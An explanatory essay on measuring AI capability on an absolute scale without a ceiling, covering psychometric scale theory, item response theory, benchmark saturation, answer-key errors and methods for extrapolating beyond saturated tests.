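# Can AI capability be measured on an absolute scale with no ceiling?

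## What an absolute scale without a ceiling would have to do

Most tests of AI systems are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, scored by the percentage a system gets right. Researchers use them to compare models, track progress and judge whether a new model needs stricter safeguards than the last one. But a score cannot exceed 100%, and strong models tend to get close to that limit soon after a benchmark appears.

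Suppose one model scores 97% and another 98% on a test of 100 questions. The one-question difference may be luck, since scores in this range have a standard error of about one and a half percentage points. It may come from errors in the answer key. If three of the official answers are wrong, a model that is always correct scores 97%. Or the second model may be far stronger, but the test has no questions hard enough to show it. We can't tell from the two scores which explanation is right. Such a test is usually called saturated, and the point above which a test no longer distinguishes between stronger systems is its ceiling.

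Some researchers therefore want a scale more like those for length or temperature, with no upper limit and unaffected by who else takes the test. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, proposes one, arguing that any benchmark whose difficulty is based on humans or current AI systems becomes circular or soon saturates. Such a scale matters most when a score triggers an action. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that levels of oversight and licensing thresholds should be based on validated measures, as safety standards are in other industries. If a test's ceiling lies below a danger threshold, a model just short of the threshold and a model far past it can both get near-perfect scores, so the scores provide no basis for treating them differently.

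### Difficulty, ability and the curve that joins them

This section uses terms from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities. An *item* is one question or task in a test, and an *examinee* is the system or person taking it. An item's *difficulty* is its position on a scale where success becomes rarer as values rise. An examinee's *characteristic curve* plots its chance of success against difficulty, usually falling in an S-shape from near 100% to near zero. The examinee's *ability* is the difficulty at which this curve crosses 50%.

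An examinee that solves 90% of items at difficulty 1, 50% at difficulty 3 and 10% at difficulty 5 has an ability of 3. People normally fit an S-shaped logistic curve to such points. On this curve, the odds of success fall by the same factor with every unit of difficulty, in this case a factor of three. The odds are 9 to 1 at difficulty 1, 3 to 1 at difficulty 2 (a success rate of 75%), even at 3, 1 to 3 at 4, and 1 to 9 at 5. An examinee with an ability of 3 can therefore miss some items below that difficulty and solve some above it.

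A model with an ability of 3 can get almost any percentage score, depending on how hard the test's items are. It should get about 82% on a test with eighty items of difficulty 1 and twenty of difficulty 3, but 26% on one with twenty items of difficulty 1 and eighty of difficulty 5. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, make the same point with a real model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. On roughly 3,800 items that mainly demand knowledge of the natural sciences, graded for difficulty from 0 to 5, the model averaged 62% and its fitted ability was 4.3. If the 699 hardest of those items were each repeated 500 times, its average would drop below 40%, but its success rate at each difficulty level and its fitted ability would stay the same.

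If all 100 items have difficulty 1 and the odds of a correct answer fall threefold per unit of difficulty for both models from the beginning, such a curve gives an ability of about 4.16 for a score of 97% and 4.54 for 98%, a gap of nearly 0.4. The gap between 50% and 51% would be only 0.04. A percentage point near the top of the test therefore represents about ten times as large a difference in ability as one in the middle, and a single lucky guess or wrong answer key there can shift the estimate by that much. Converting percentages into abilities doesn't raise the test's ceiling, which requires harder items.

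The conversion also brings in assumptions. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of capability only under some theory of what capability is, and that most AI evaluations do not state theirs. Plain averaging treats every item as equally informative, whereas a statistical model that estimates a hidden ability can assign different abilities to two systems with equal accuracy because they failed on different items. Jo and Wilson also note that the theories behind both methods treat a person's mistakes as random noise, but language models make systematic mistakes that depend on phrasing, sampling settings and the surrounding prompt. A language model's ability value therefore applies only to the stated test conditions.

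Most of the instruments proposed for AI fit this curve but get their difficulty numbers from different sources. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a logistic curve describes success well when difficulty is a parameter of a simple addition or anagram task, and when it is the time a person needs for the task. Item response theory, the standard statistical method of psychometrics, infers difficulties from the record of who solved what. Zhou and colleagues have a language model grade each item against written descriptions. The research organisation METR uses the working time of skilled humans, and Hernández-Orallo uses a quantity in bits, derived from the length and running time of a program that yields the answer. All of these instruments plot the share of items solved on the vertical axis, so whether the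 scale is absolute and whether it has a ceiling depend on how difficulty is measured on the horizontal axis.

### Lessons from the thermometer

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how far one can change their numbers without losing what they represent. Statisticians have long criticized his classification, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to its use as a guide to data analysis. But people still commonly use its terms to discuss how much a scale's numbers can mean.

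On an *ordinal* scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order matters, so any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. On an *interval* scale, differences matter too. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit (50, 68, 86). But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention, and in Fahrenheit the ratio of the same two temperatures is 1.36. A *ratio* scale has a true zero, so the only way to convert its values to another unit is to multiply them by a constant. Kelvin and Rankine are both ratio scales that start at absolute zero, though Rankine uses Fahrenheit-sized degrees. On both, the value for 20 degrees Celsius is 3.5% higher than the value for 10.

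Stevens's later table of 1959, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists raw test scores among its examples of ordinal scales. On that reading, 98% is more than 97%, but the scale doesn't show by how much. Stevens thought that useful intelligence tests were ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones, and that nobody needed to define zero intelligence, since human attributes vary over a range that is small compared with their distance from zero. Zhou and colleagues think this reason doesn't apply to machines, because engineers can reduce the computation available to a system to nothing, which supplies a natural zero. They therefore argue that AI evaluation should aim for ratio scales.

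The pattern of right and wrong answers cannot by itself settle which spacing of difficulties is correct. If we relabel the difficulties in the worked example from 1, 3 and 5 to 1, 9 and 25, their order and every success rate stay the same, but the ability becomes 9 and the two equal steps become steps of 8 and 16. A differently shaped curve relating ability and difficulty to success rate then fits the results just as well. The unit therefore has to come from an assumption about the curve or from something outside the test results.

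The relevant sense of "absolute" also comes from the measurement of temperature. By the 1840s physicists had excellent air thermometers, which defined equal steps of temperature by equal expansions of a gas. Henri Victor Regnault had shown that thermometers filled with different gases agreed closely. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, objected that this definition still referred to one particular substance. He proposed defining a degree as the temperature drop over which an ideal heat engine gets a fixed amount of mechanical work from a unit of heat. That amount does not depend on the substance in the engine, so he called the scale absolute.

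In a test, the group of people or models used to set the difficulties corresponds to the gas in a thermometer. From here on, "absolute" means that a system's value on a scale does not depend on which other systems or people took the test. Zhou and colleagues call such measurements "non-populational". The term also has a different technical meaning in measurement theory, where an absolute scale is one obtained by counting, so even the unit is fixed. A scale that is absolute in the sense used here need not have a true zero. Thomson's 1848 scale had none, and he remarked that no finite temperature on it could reach the point at −273 degrees on the air thermometer. He arrived at the version with a zero in 1854.

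AI models are a much worse reference substance than air. Regnault's gases agreed with one another and stayed the same from year to year, whereas Zhou and colleagues observe that two statistical analyses of language models, done only months apart, found different underlying factors after the set of models had changed. A scale can refer to living things without this problem if they are used only to choose the unit. Romero and colleagues give the example of horsepower, which James Watt based on horses and which can express the power that a mill or a light bulb needs. Because the unit is fixed, the mill's rating stays the same when horses get stronger.

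### Four requirements

A scale that is absolute and has no ceiling must meet four separate requirements. An instrument may do well on one and fail another.

1. **Difficulty without a population.** Someone must be able to assign an item its difficulty before any group of test-takers has tried it. Otherwise the top of the scale is out of reach by construction. If every examinee fails an item, the results show that it is hard for all of them and give no hint whether it lies just above the best one or far beyond. Hernández-Orallo makes this objection to item response theory.

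2. **A stable unit and, if possible, a zero.** The step from 8 to 9 has to mean the same as the step from 1 to 2. Without that, nobody can tell from the scale whether progress is speeding up. A true zero would add meaningful ratios, such as one system having twice the ability of another. It is desirable, but a scale can be absolute and open-ended without it.

3. **A supply of valid items above the best current system.** Hard items are easy to make badly. The series 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if each number doubles and with 14 if the gaps grow by two, so a system that "fails" may have found the other rule. Length can pass for difficulty too. Zhou and colleagues describe exercises that bundle ten simple additions and count only a perfect set. A system that gets each sum right 97% of the time, with independent errors, then passes 74% of the exercises, although none of them requires any more arithmetic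 than a single sum does.

4. **Scoring that needs no human judge.** A judge who cannot follow an answer cannot grade it, and the judge's own ability becomes the ceiling. The way out is to use problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and pose the product as a factoring problem. The setter knows the answer without having solved anything, and a computer checks a proposed one in an instant. The price is that the test covers only work of this checkable kind, which leaves out most essays, plans and advice.

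An instrument could do well on all four and still be of little use. One example is a test of multiplying two *n*-digit numbers, with *n* as the difficulty. The difficulty is known in advance, the supply of items is endless and a machine can score them. The unit is open to argument, since going from two digits to three may be a larger step than going from twenty to twenty-one. The bigger problem is that the scale measures only one narrow skill, even though it is independent of the group tested and has no built-in top. Ordinary software multiplies numbers of any practical length without error, so it would score higher than every mathematician. Romero and colleagues also note that scales defined by the content of a task, such as how many two-digit numbers a person can remember, do not share a unit with one another. Combining several of them into a general measure takes a further step, which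 often makes the result depend on a human population again.

### Two senses of extrapolation

People who say that a scale "extrapolates" beyond present systems may mean either of two things.

One requirement is to place a system above all the items it has tried. Suppose the hardest items in a test have difficulty 5 and a new model solves 90% of them. If its odds of success fall threefold per unit of difficulty, as in the earlier example, its ability is 7, although it has never seen an item of difficulty 7. If the odds only halve with each unit, its ability is about 8.2. The estimate therefore depends on how fast the odds fall above difficulty 5, which nobody has observed, and this matters more as the score approaches 100%. At 98%, the two assumptions give about 8.5 and 10.6. At 100%, the test gives only a lower bound on ability.

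The other is predicting success on harder items that nobody has tried yet. For the examinee with an ability of 3, the curve implies odds of 1 to 81 at difficulty 7, or about one success in 82 attempts. This prediction about particular items can turn out false, because the examinee may know a shortcut or its failures may depend on something the difficulty scale doesn't measure. Zhou and colleagues rely on a similar prediction when they expect that adding items of level 7 or 8 to their test would hardly change the measured abilities of older models, because those models would mostly fail the new items.

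An evaluator can place a system above the old items using a guess at the slope and the difficulties of those items, which can be inferred from other test-takers' results. Predicting success on a new item also requires knowing that item's difficulty before anyone has solved it. Past test-takers' results don't provide that difficulty unless some feature of the new item connects it to the items they tried.

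## The ceilings that existing benchmarks hit

A test can stop distinguishing between strong systems for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. The systems may solve every problem in it. The answer key may contain so many mistakes that even a perfect solver loses points. The scoring rule may give no credit for doing better than people. Or nobody may be able to write and check harder questions.

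### Running out of questions

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4 contains the research-level problems. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

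These two scores come from different versions of the test. The original Tier 4 had 50 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch AI replaced it with a corrected set of 43. The breakdown on systems-analysis.ru lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems, which leaves 31 unchanged. The best model of July 2025 scored 5% on the original set, which means it solved two or three problems. Even if all three were among the 31 unchanged ones, it solved at most about 10% of those, so the correction explains little of the rise.

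It is much harder to say how far GPT-6 Astra's ability exceeds the test's difficulty. Its score of 97.6% means it missed one of 43 problems, which is statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 88% to 99.9%. If all the problems had the same difficulty and the odds of success fell threefold per unit of difficulty, as in the earlier examples, the model's ability could be anywhere from 1.8 to 6.8 units above that difficulty. Other kinds of scale also run out of hard enough items. METR, for example, says its estimates above 16 hours of human working time are unreliable with its current tasks.

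### Mistakes in the answer key

Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath affected far more problems than originally estimated. ValueTheMarkets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*, a secondary source, gives the original estimate of the error rate as 7% to 10%. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the June release, it had addressed errors in 42% of them. Mathematicians had written and vetted all of these problems, so expert review alone had missed most of the mistakes.

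Suppose 10% of a test's official answers are wrong, the top of that early estimate, and a correct answer to such an item never matches the key. Every system then scores nine tenths of what it should, and a perfect solver gets 90%. The error is much larger once we convert scores into abilities. In the table below, all items have the same difficulty, each unit of ability triples the odds of success, and the evaluator fits the usual curve, unaware of the wrong answers in the key.

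| True ability, in units above the items' difficulty | Success rate with a correct key | Score with 10% wrong keys | Ability the evaluator infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | −0.2 |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 98.8% | 88.9% | 1.9 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 89.9% | 2.0 |

No system can appear to be more than 2 units above the items, however able it is. The two strongest systems in the table are 2 units apart but look almost equal. Harder items don't solve this if their answer keys contain as many mistakes. An evaluator who knows the error rate can adjust the curve for it, but then has to distinguish 4 from 6 by a single percentage point.

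Failures also become less informative as models improve. For the system with a true ability of 4, about nine in ten "failures" are items with a wrong answer key. Anyone who looks through the best models' errors to learn what is still hard for these models will mostly find broken items. Item response theory has the same problem, because an item that nobody answers "correctly" looks extremely hard.

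SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if all the tasks outside the audit are sound. If those tests rejected every solution that differed from the original programmer's, a perfect programmer who had never seen the originals would score no more than 84%.

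A model that has memorised the original solutions can exceed that limit. OpenAI found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. A higher score at the top of such a benchmark may therefore reflect better memory instead of better programming. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites SWE-bench Verified as an example of a plateau caused by the test rather than by a limit on what models can do.

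Wrong answer keys do less harm to rankings than to scores. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised all models' scores but left their order broadly the same. We would expect this if the errors had lowered every model's score by a similar proportion. A test with many errors can therefore be good enough for choosing the better of two models but useless for measuring the gap between them.

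### Scores that stop at the human level

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules by playing. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, compares the number of actions an AI system needs with the number human players needed. If the human reference for a game is 40 actions, a system that needs 40 gets full marks for efficiency. A system that needs only 30 is more efficient, but its overall score across the whole set still cannot exceed 100%.

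At first this hardly mattered, since the best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September the foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. How close the model is to the ceiling therefore depends on the harness, which illustrates Jo and Wilson's point that a score only applies to the conditions of the test.

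A benchmark can compare systems with humans without this ceiling. It could report the ratio of human actions to the system's actions and let it rise above 1, just as an engine can have more than one horsepower. But each game has a shortest possible solution, which would still limit the ratio. If people need 40 actions and the shortest solution takes 25, the ratio can't go above 1.6. The ratio would also change if the foundation recruited better players, unless it fixed the human reference permanently.

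### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues studied saturation across 60 text benchmarks. They searched 61 reports from major AI developers, kept benchmarks that appeared in at least five of them and had usable leaderboards, and added others to cover more languages and formats. A team of 23 researchers recorded properties such as age, size, language and how the questions were created. The analysis relates 14 properties to saturation.

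They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. The definition doesn't depend on human performance. Models that all outperform people may still differ measurably from one another, so a benchmark can remain useful after they have passed the human score.

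To measure this, they take the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$ and divide it by its statistical uncertainty:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items. The index $S$ is 1 if the five models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Values of at least 0.7 count as high saturation, and values of at least 0.9 as very high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

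The uncertainty is calculated with the square root of $n$, where the usual formula has $n$, because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand and Akhtar and colleagues did not want the largest ones to dominate. As a result, the index treats 500 items as if they were about 22. If the best model scores 95% on a 500-item test and the fifth-best scores 90%, the index is 0.67, just short of high saturation. With the usual formula it would be about 0.0001, which means that the test separates the models very well.

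When they repeated the analysis with the normal formula, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The claim that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on which formula is used. It is safer to use the index to rank benchmarks by saturation.

The index also doesn't check the second condition in the definition. It treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so the leading model always reaches it. On a 500-item test where the best model scores 22% and the fifth 20%, the index is 0.97, though even the best model fails 78% of the items. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that high values can occur at low scores and that such a benchmark may start to separate models again after a technical advance. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have merely stagnated.

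Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those from the last two years. This difference was not statistically significant on its own, but when the researchers modelled all the properties together, age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The link with the number of items is partly built into the index, because a larger $n$ reduces the uncertainty in the formula and so lowers the index even if the models' scores stay the same.

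Benchmarks with expert-written questions held up better than others of similar age. Keeping test questions private made no measurable difference, and neither did asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice. But only four of the benchmarks were private, so a large benefit from privacy could have gone undetected. Expert design may also delay saturation more than prevent it. ARC-AGI was one of the examples of a durable benchmark, but ARC Prize has since verified that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

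The study found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks, ranging from wrong answers and ambiguous questions to test items that had leaked into training data. The affected benchmarks were more saturated, but also much older on average (51.5 months against 30.9). The data can't show whether the flaws help models to converge or people have had more time to find flaws in old tests.

### The people who write the questions

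Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that it becomes more and more expensive to keep commissioning harder expert questions. In their model, a question provides the most information when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best systems. Those systems all pass much easier questions and all fail much harder ones, so neither kind separates them. Evaluators must therefore keep replacing questions as models improve.

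They then argue that harder items need better experts, who must know their field, understand how AI models fail and be able to design a fair test. Few people can do all this. A thousand average question writers would mostly produce more easy or medium-difficulty questions, and we would learn little from these about the best models. They conclude that the cost of a useful item rises at an increasing rate as the best systems become more capable.

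Their mathematics doesn't establish that last claim, since they derive the upward-bending replacement cost from a cost curve they already assume bends upward. Their evidence is pay data for more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals at micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. On average, these professionals earned 15% to 25% more per hour there than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

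This suggests that people who can do hard evaluation tasks are scarce, but it doesn't show that costs accelerate. The data only sort tasks into quarters by difficulty, so whether a cost curve bends upward depends on how far apart we place those quarters. The comparison also doesn't measure change over time. Testing the claim would require the cost of producing and checking a valid item for each new generation of models.

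FrontierMath supports a somewhat different version of the argument, in which the scarce resource is reliable checking. Epoch AI could find mathematicians to write very hard problems, but a large share of those problems needed correction. Esposito and Zhang themselves list contested correct answers among the typical features of hard items. If they are right, the items meant to extend the scale upward are also the most likely to have a wrong answer key. AI can help with the checking, as it did in Epoch AI's review, although people still had to confirm the errors it flagged.

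The argument also applies only to items whose difficulty comes from the writer's skill, so it doesn't cover factoring problems like those described earlier. Another way to avoid the limit is to use problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 of these, selected by a mathematician and stated in a formal language that lets a computer check proofs. Esposito and Zhang's case is much stronger for tasks that have no such check, like a difficult diagnosis or a legal question without precedent.

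### Getting more out of solved items

A percentage score leaves out nearly everything a model wrote during a test. Two models may both solve a programming task, one directly and the other after many failed attempts. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions test whether such differences indicate how the models would do on harder items.

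The researchers recreate saturation with old results. For each half-year, they use the previous half-year's models as references and the new models as targets. An item counts as solved if the three strongest reference models all answer it correctly, and all other items are hidden. The researchers calculate each model's actual ability from the hidden items with item response theory, then try to predict the new models' abilities from up to 100 solved items per subject. They use only transcripts of correct answers, so the predictions can't rely on how many items a model got right.

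In the best method, a language model judges which of two correct answers to the same item came from the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders, in case it favours the first or second position. The researchers first calibrate the judge on pairs of reference models of known ability. Suppose the judge prefers the stronger of two reference models by odds of 3 to 1 when they are one unit of ability apart. If it then prefers a new model to one of the references by 9 to 1, the new model should be about two units above that reference. The researchers combine many such comparisons into a final estimate, which they pull towards the references' average when the evidence is weak.

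Over 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this method had a mean squared error of 0.26. A baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models had one of 1.37. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 0.5 units for this method and 1.2 for the baseline. The coding abilities of the eight models from late 2025 ranged from −0.9 to 1.1. Three other methods did far worse than the pairwise judge, with mean squared errors between 0.86 and 1.01. One used simple features such as length and choice of words, another used numerical representations of the text, and the third used a judge that graded one answer at a time.

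But the baseline is easy to beat, because it treats new models as no better than old ones. By the paper's own estimates, average coding ability rose from −0.9 in early 2025 to 0.3 in late 2025. Assuming the same rise again gives a prediction of 1.5 for every model of early 2026, and the actual average was 1.3. This prediction has a mean squared error of about 0.14, against 0.11 for the judge and 1.64 for the baseline in that period. The comparison is rough, because these estimates use all items and not just the hidden ones. Still, much of the judge's advantage over the baseline may come from predicting that models improve, which a simple trend line also does. Unlike a trend line, however, the judge can give different predictions for different new models.

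The judge did best on coding and cybersecurity, the only two subjects in which it beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. Models work on these tasks in many steps and use tools, so their transcripts contain more to compare. Removing the models' visible reasoning raised the judge's error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Developers often hide this reasoning in their most capable products, but the judge still beat the baseline on coding for all six closed models that the researchers tested without it.

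The most important test of a scale meant to work beyond current systems is whether it stays accurate after a sudden advance. In early 2025 the first widely available reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering. Judges from late 2024 rated these models' mathematical ability 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models, compared with 0.24 for the three other new models. Hiding the reasoning text roughly halved the error, so the text's unfamiliar form explained at most part of it. A safety evaluator who relied on this method would have underestimated new models just when their ability had jumped.

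In one worked example, two models correctly answered a physics question, and the judge preferred the answer with a full derivation, whichever answer came first. That derivation contained a false statement about the sum of two squares, which the judge missed. When the judge graded the same answers separately on a scale from 1 to 10, where 6 meant the top 1% of humans, it gave both a 6. Judges may reward explicit derivations whether or not they are correct. If so, developers could raise their models' estimated ability by training them to write more derivations.

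More transcripts don't necessarily help, either. In some subjects the error stayed the same or grew as the researchers added items, which suggests that the judge has consistent biases that don't average out. The method also needs harder items, because it can only calibrate the judge on reference models whose abilities have already been measured. Dropping the strongest reference models hurt the predictions much more than dropping the weakest. Once models solve all the available items, evaluators can no longer add stronger reference models, and they have to extrapolate further from the old ones with each new generation.

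## Estimating ability and difficulty together from who solves what

The reference models' ability values in that study came from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychometricians developed for tests in which people answer different sets of questions. PIRLS, an international survey of pupils' reading, uses IRT because each pupil answers only some of the questions.

IRT needs only a table of who solved what. An item counts as hard if able examinees fail it, and an examinee counts as able for solving hard items. Because these estimates depend on each other, software adjusts all the abilities and difficulties together until they make the observed table as probable as possible. Nobody has to judge how hard an item is, and the examinees can all be machines. But every difficulty estimate comes from the examinees' own results, which limits how high the scale can reach.

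### Three formulas for the chance of success

The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if examinee $i$ solves item $j$ and 0 otherwise, $P$ is the probability, $\theta_i$ is the examinee's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $e$ is about 2.718. The probability of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. An examinee solves 50% of the items at its own level, 73% of those one unit below it and 27% of those one unit above. Each unit changes the odds of success by a factor of $e$, instead of the factor of three used in the earlier examples.

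The two-parameter model gives each item a slope $a_j$, also called its discrimination:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

An examinee one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time if the item's slope is 2, but only 62% of the time if it is 0.5. Items with a steep slope separate examinees near their difficulty very well, but give little information about anyone else.

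On a multiple-choice test, even a hopeless examinee gets some items right. The three-parameter model therefore adds a guessing rate $c_j$, which is about 0.25 for a question with four options:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = c_j + (1-c_j)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

An examinee whose ability equals the item's difficulty now succeeds 62.5% of the time. The 50% definition of ability still works if we first subtract the guesses and rescale the remaining scores to run from 0 to 100%.

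### Comparing examinees independently of the items

Rasch claimed that his model makes it possible to compare two people without the result depending on which items they took. He called this property specific objectivity. It follows from the odds. Examinee $i$ has odds of $e^{\theta_i-b_j}$ on item $j$, and examinee $k$ has odds of $e^{\theta_k-b_j}$. When we divide one by the other, the difficulty drops out:

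$$\frac{e^{\theta_i-b_j}}{e^{\theta_k-b_j}} = e^{\theta_i-\theta_k}$$

Suppose two models have abilities of 2 and 1. On an item of difficulty 0, their success rates are 88% and 73%, and on an item of difficulty 3, they are 27% and 12%. The stronger model's odds of success are 2.7 times the weaker one's on both items, even though the percentages differ a lot.

An evaluator can compare two models without knowing any item's difficulty by keeping only the items that exactly one of them solved. For any such item, the odds that the solver was model A rather than model B are $e^{\theta_A-\theta_B}$. If A alone solved 30 items and B alone solved 10, the estimated odds are 3 to 1, so A's ability is about 1.1 units higher (the natural logarithm of 3).

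This comes close to what an absolute scale requires, since the distance between two systems doesn't depend on who else took the test. But several conditions have to hold:

- All items must have the same slope. If slopes differ, the ratio of odds becomes $e^{a_j(\theta_i-\theta_k)}$. For two models one unit apart, that is 2.7 on an item with slope 1 and 7.4 on an item with slope 2.
- Guessing must not matter. With a guessing rate of 25%, the ratio in the example above falls to 2.6 on the easy item and 1.6 on the hard one.
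- One ability must account for success on all the items. If one model is better at mathematics and another at programming, the choice of items decides which comes out ahead.
- Answers must be independent of one another once we take ability into account. Ten questions about the same passage break this condition, because a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong.

Researchers mostly have to assume such conditions hold for human examinees, because a person who has seen an item can't attempt it afresh. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, points out that evaluators can ask a language model the same question many times, in separate sessions, and observe its success rate. These success rates allow a test that assumes no formula for the curve. Suppose model A does at least as well on item 2 as model B does on item 1, and B does at least as well on item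 3 as model C does on item 2. If one ability per model and one difficulty per item explain the success rates, A must do at least as well on item 3 as C does on item 1. If C clearly does better, no set of abilities and difficulties can fit the results.

Passing this test would be evidence that the items measure a single quantity, but it would not show what that quantity is. The Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a benchmark that leaked into training data could pass by measuring memorisation well. Evaluators could also force a pass by deleting every item that doesn't fit.

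### Neither a zero nor a unit

Even a perfect fit leaves the numbers on the scale partly arbitrary. If a model has an ability of 3 and an item has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1.1, the exponent in the two-parameter formula is 1.1 × (3 − 1) = 2.2, which gives a success rate of 90%. Replacing every ability and difficulty $x$ with $2x+5$ and halving every slope changes the ability to 11, the difficulty to 7 and the slope to 0.55. The exponent is still 0.55 × (11 − 7) = 2.2, so the success rate is still 90%.

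The same happens for every examinee and every item, so no amount of data can distinguish the two versions. Someone has to choose the zero and the unit. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, a different choice changes the ratios between abilities but not how the differences between them compare.

But they survive only as long as we keep the S-shaped curve. The psychometrician Frederic Lord pointed out in 1975 that an uneven stretch, like the earlier change from 1, 3 and 5 to 1, 9 and 25, fits equally well with a matching curve. In the Rasch model, for instance, we can replace each ability and difficulty by its exponential, so that $\theta^* = e^{\theta}$ and $b^* = e^{b}$. The formula becomes

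$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{\theta^*_i}{\theta^*_i + b^*_j}$$

and gives exactly the same probabilities as before. Abilities of 1, 2 and 3 turn into 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. This version even appears to have a true zero, where an examinee never solves anything, and doubling the ability doubles the odds of success on every item. The same answers therefore support something that looks like an interval scale or something that looks like a ratio scale, depending on which formula we prefer.

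One mathematical argument supports the usual logistic curve. The Stanford AIMS Lab explains that if success depends only on ability minus difficulty, this is the only curve for which the number of solved items contains everything the answers reveal about ability. Anyone who reports only a total implicitly assumes this. The property is convenient, but it doesn't show that a step from 1 to 2 is the same amount of ability as a step from 8 to 9. The two-parameter model lacks this property because each item converts ability into odds at its own rate.

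### Perfect scores and unsolved items

Suppose a model solves all twenty items of a test, each with the same difficulty and a slope of 1. IRT estimates the model's ability by searching for the value that makes this result most probable.

| Ability, in units above the items' difficulty | Chance of solving one item | Chance of solving all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 69.6% |
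| 6 | 99.75% | 95.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.9% |

The probability in the last column keeps rising towards 100%, so the best-fitting ability is infinite. The result still gives a lower bound, because a model less than 1.8 units above the items would have had under a 5% chance of solving them all. If the model had failed one item, the estimate would have been 2.9 units above them.

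Most software avoids infinite estimates by adding an assumption about which abilities are plausible. If we assume abilities follow a bell curve centered on the items' difficulty with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable ability after twenty successes is 2.1. With a standard deviation of 3, it is 3.8. The test result is the same, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed spread of abilities among examinees.

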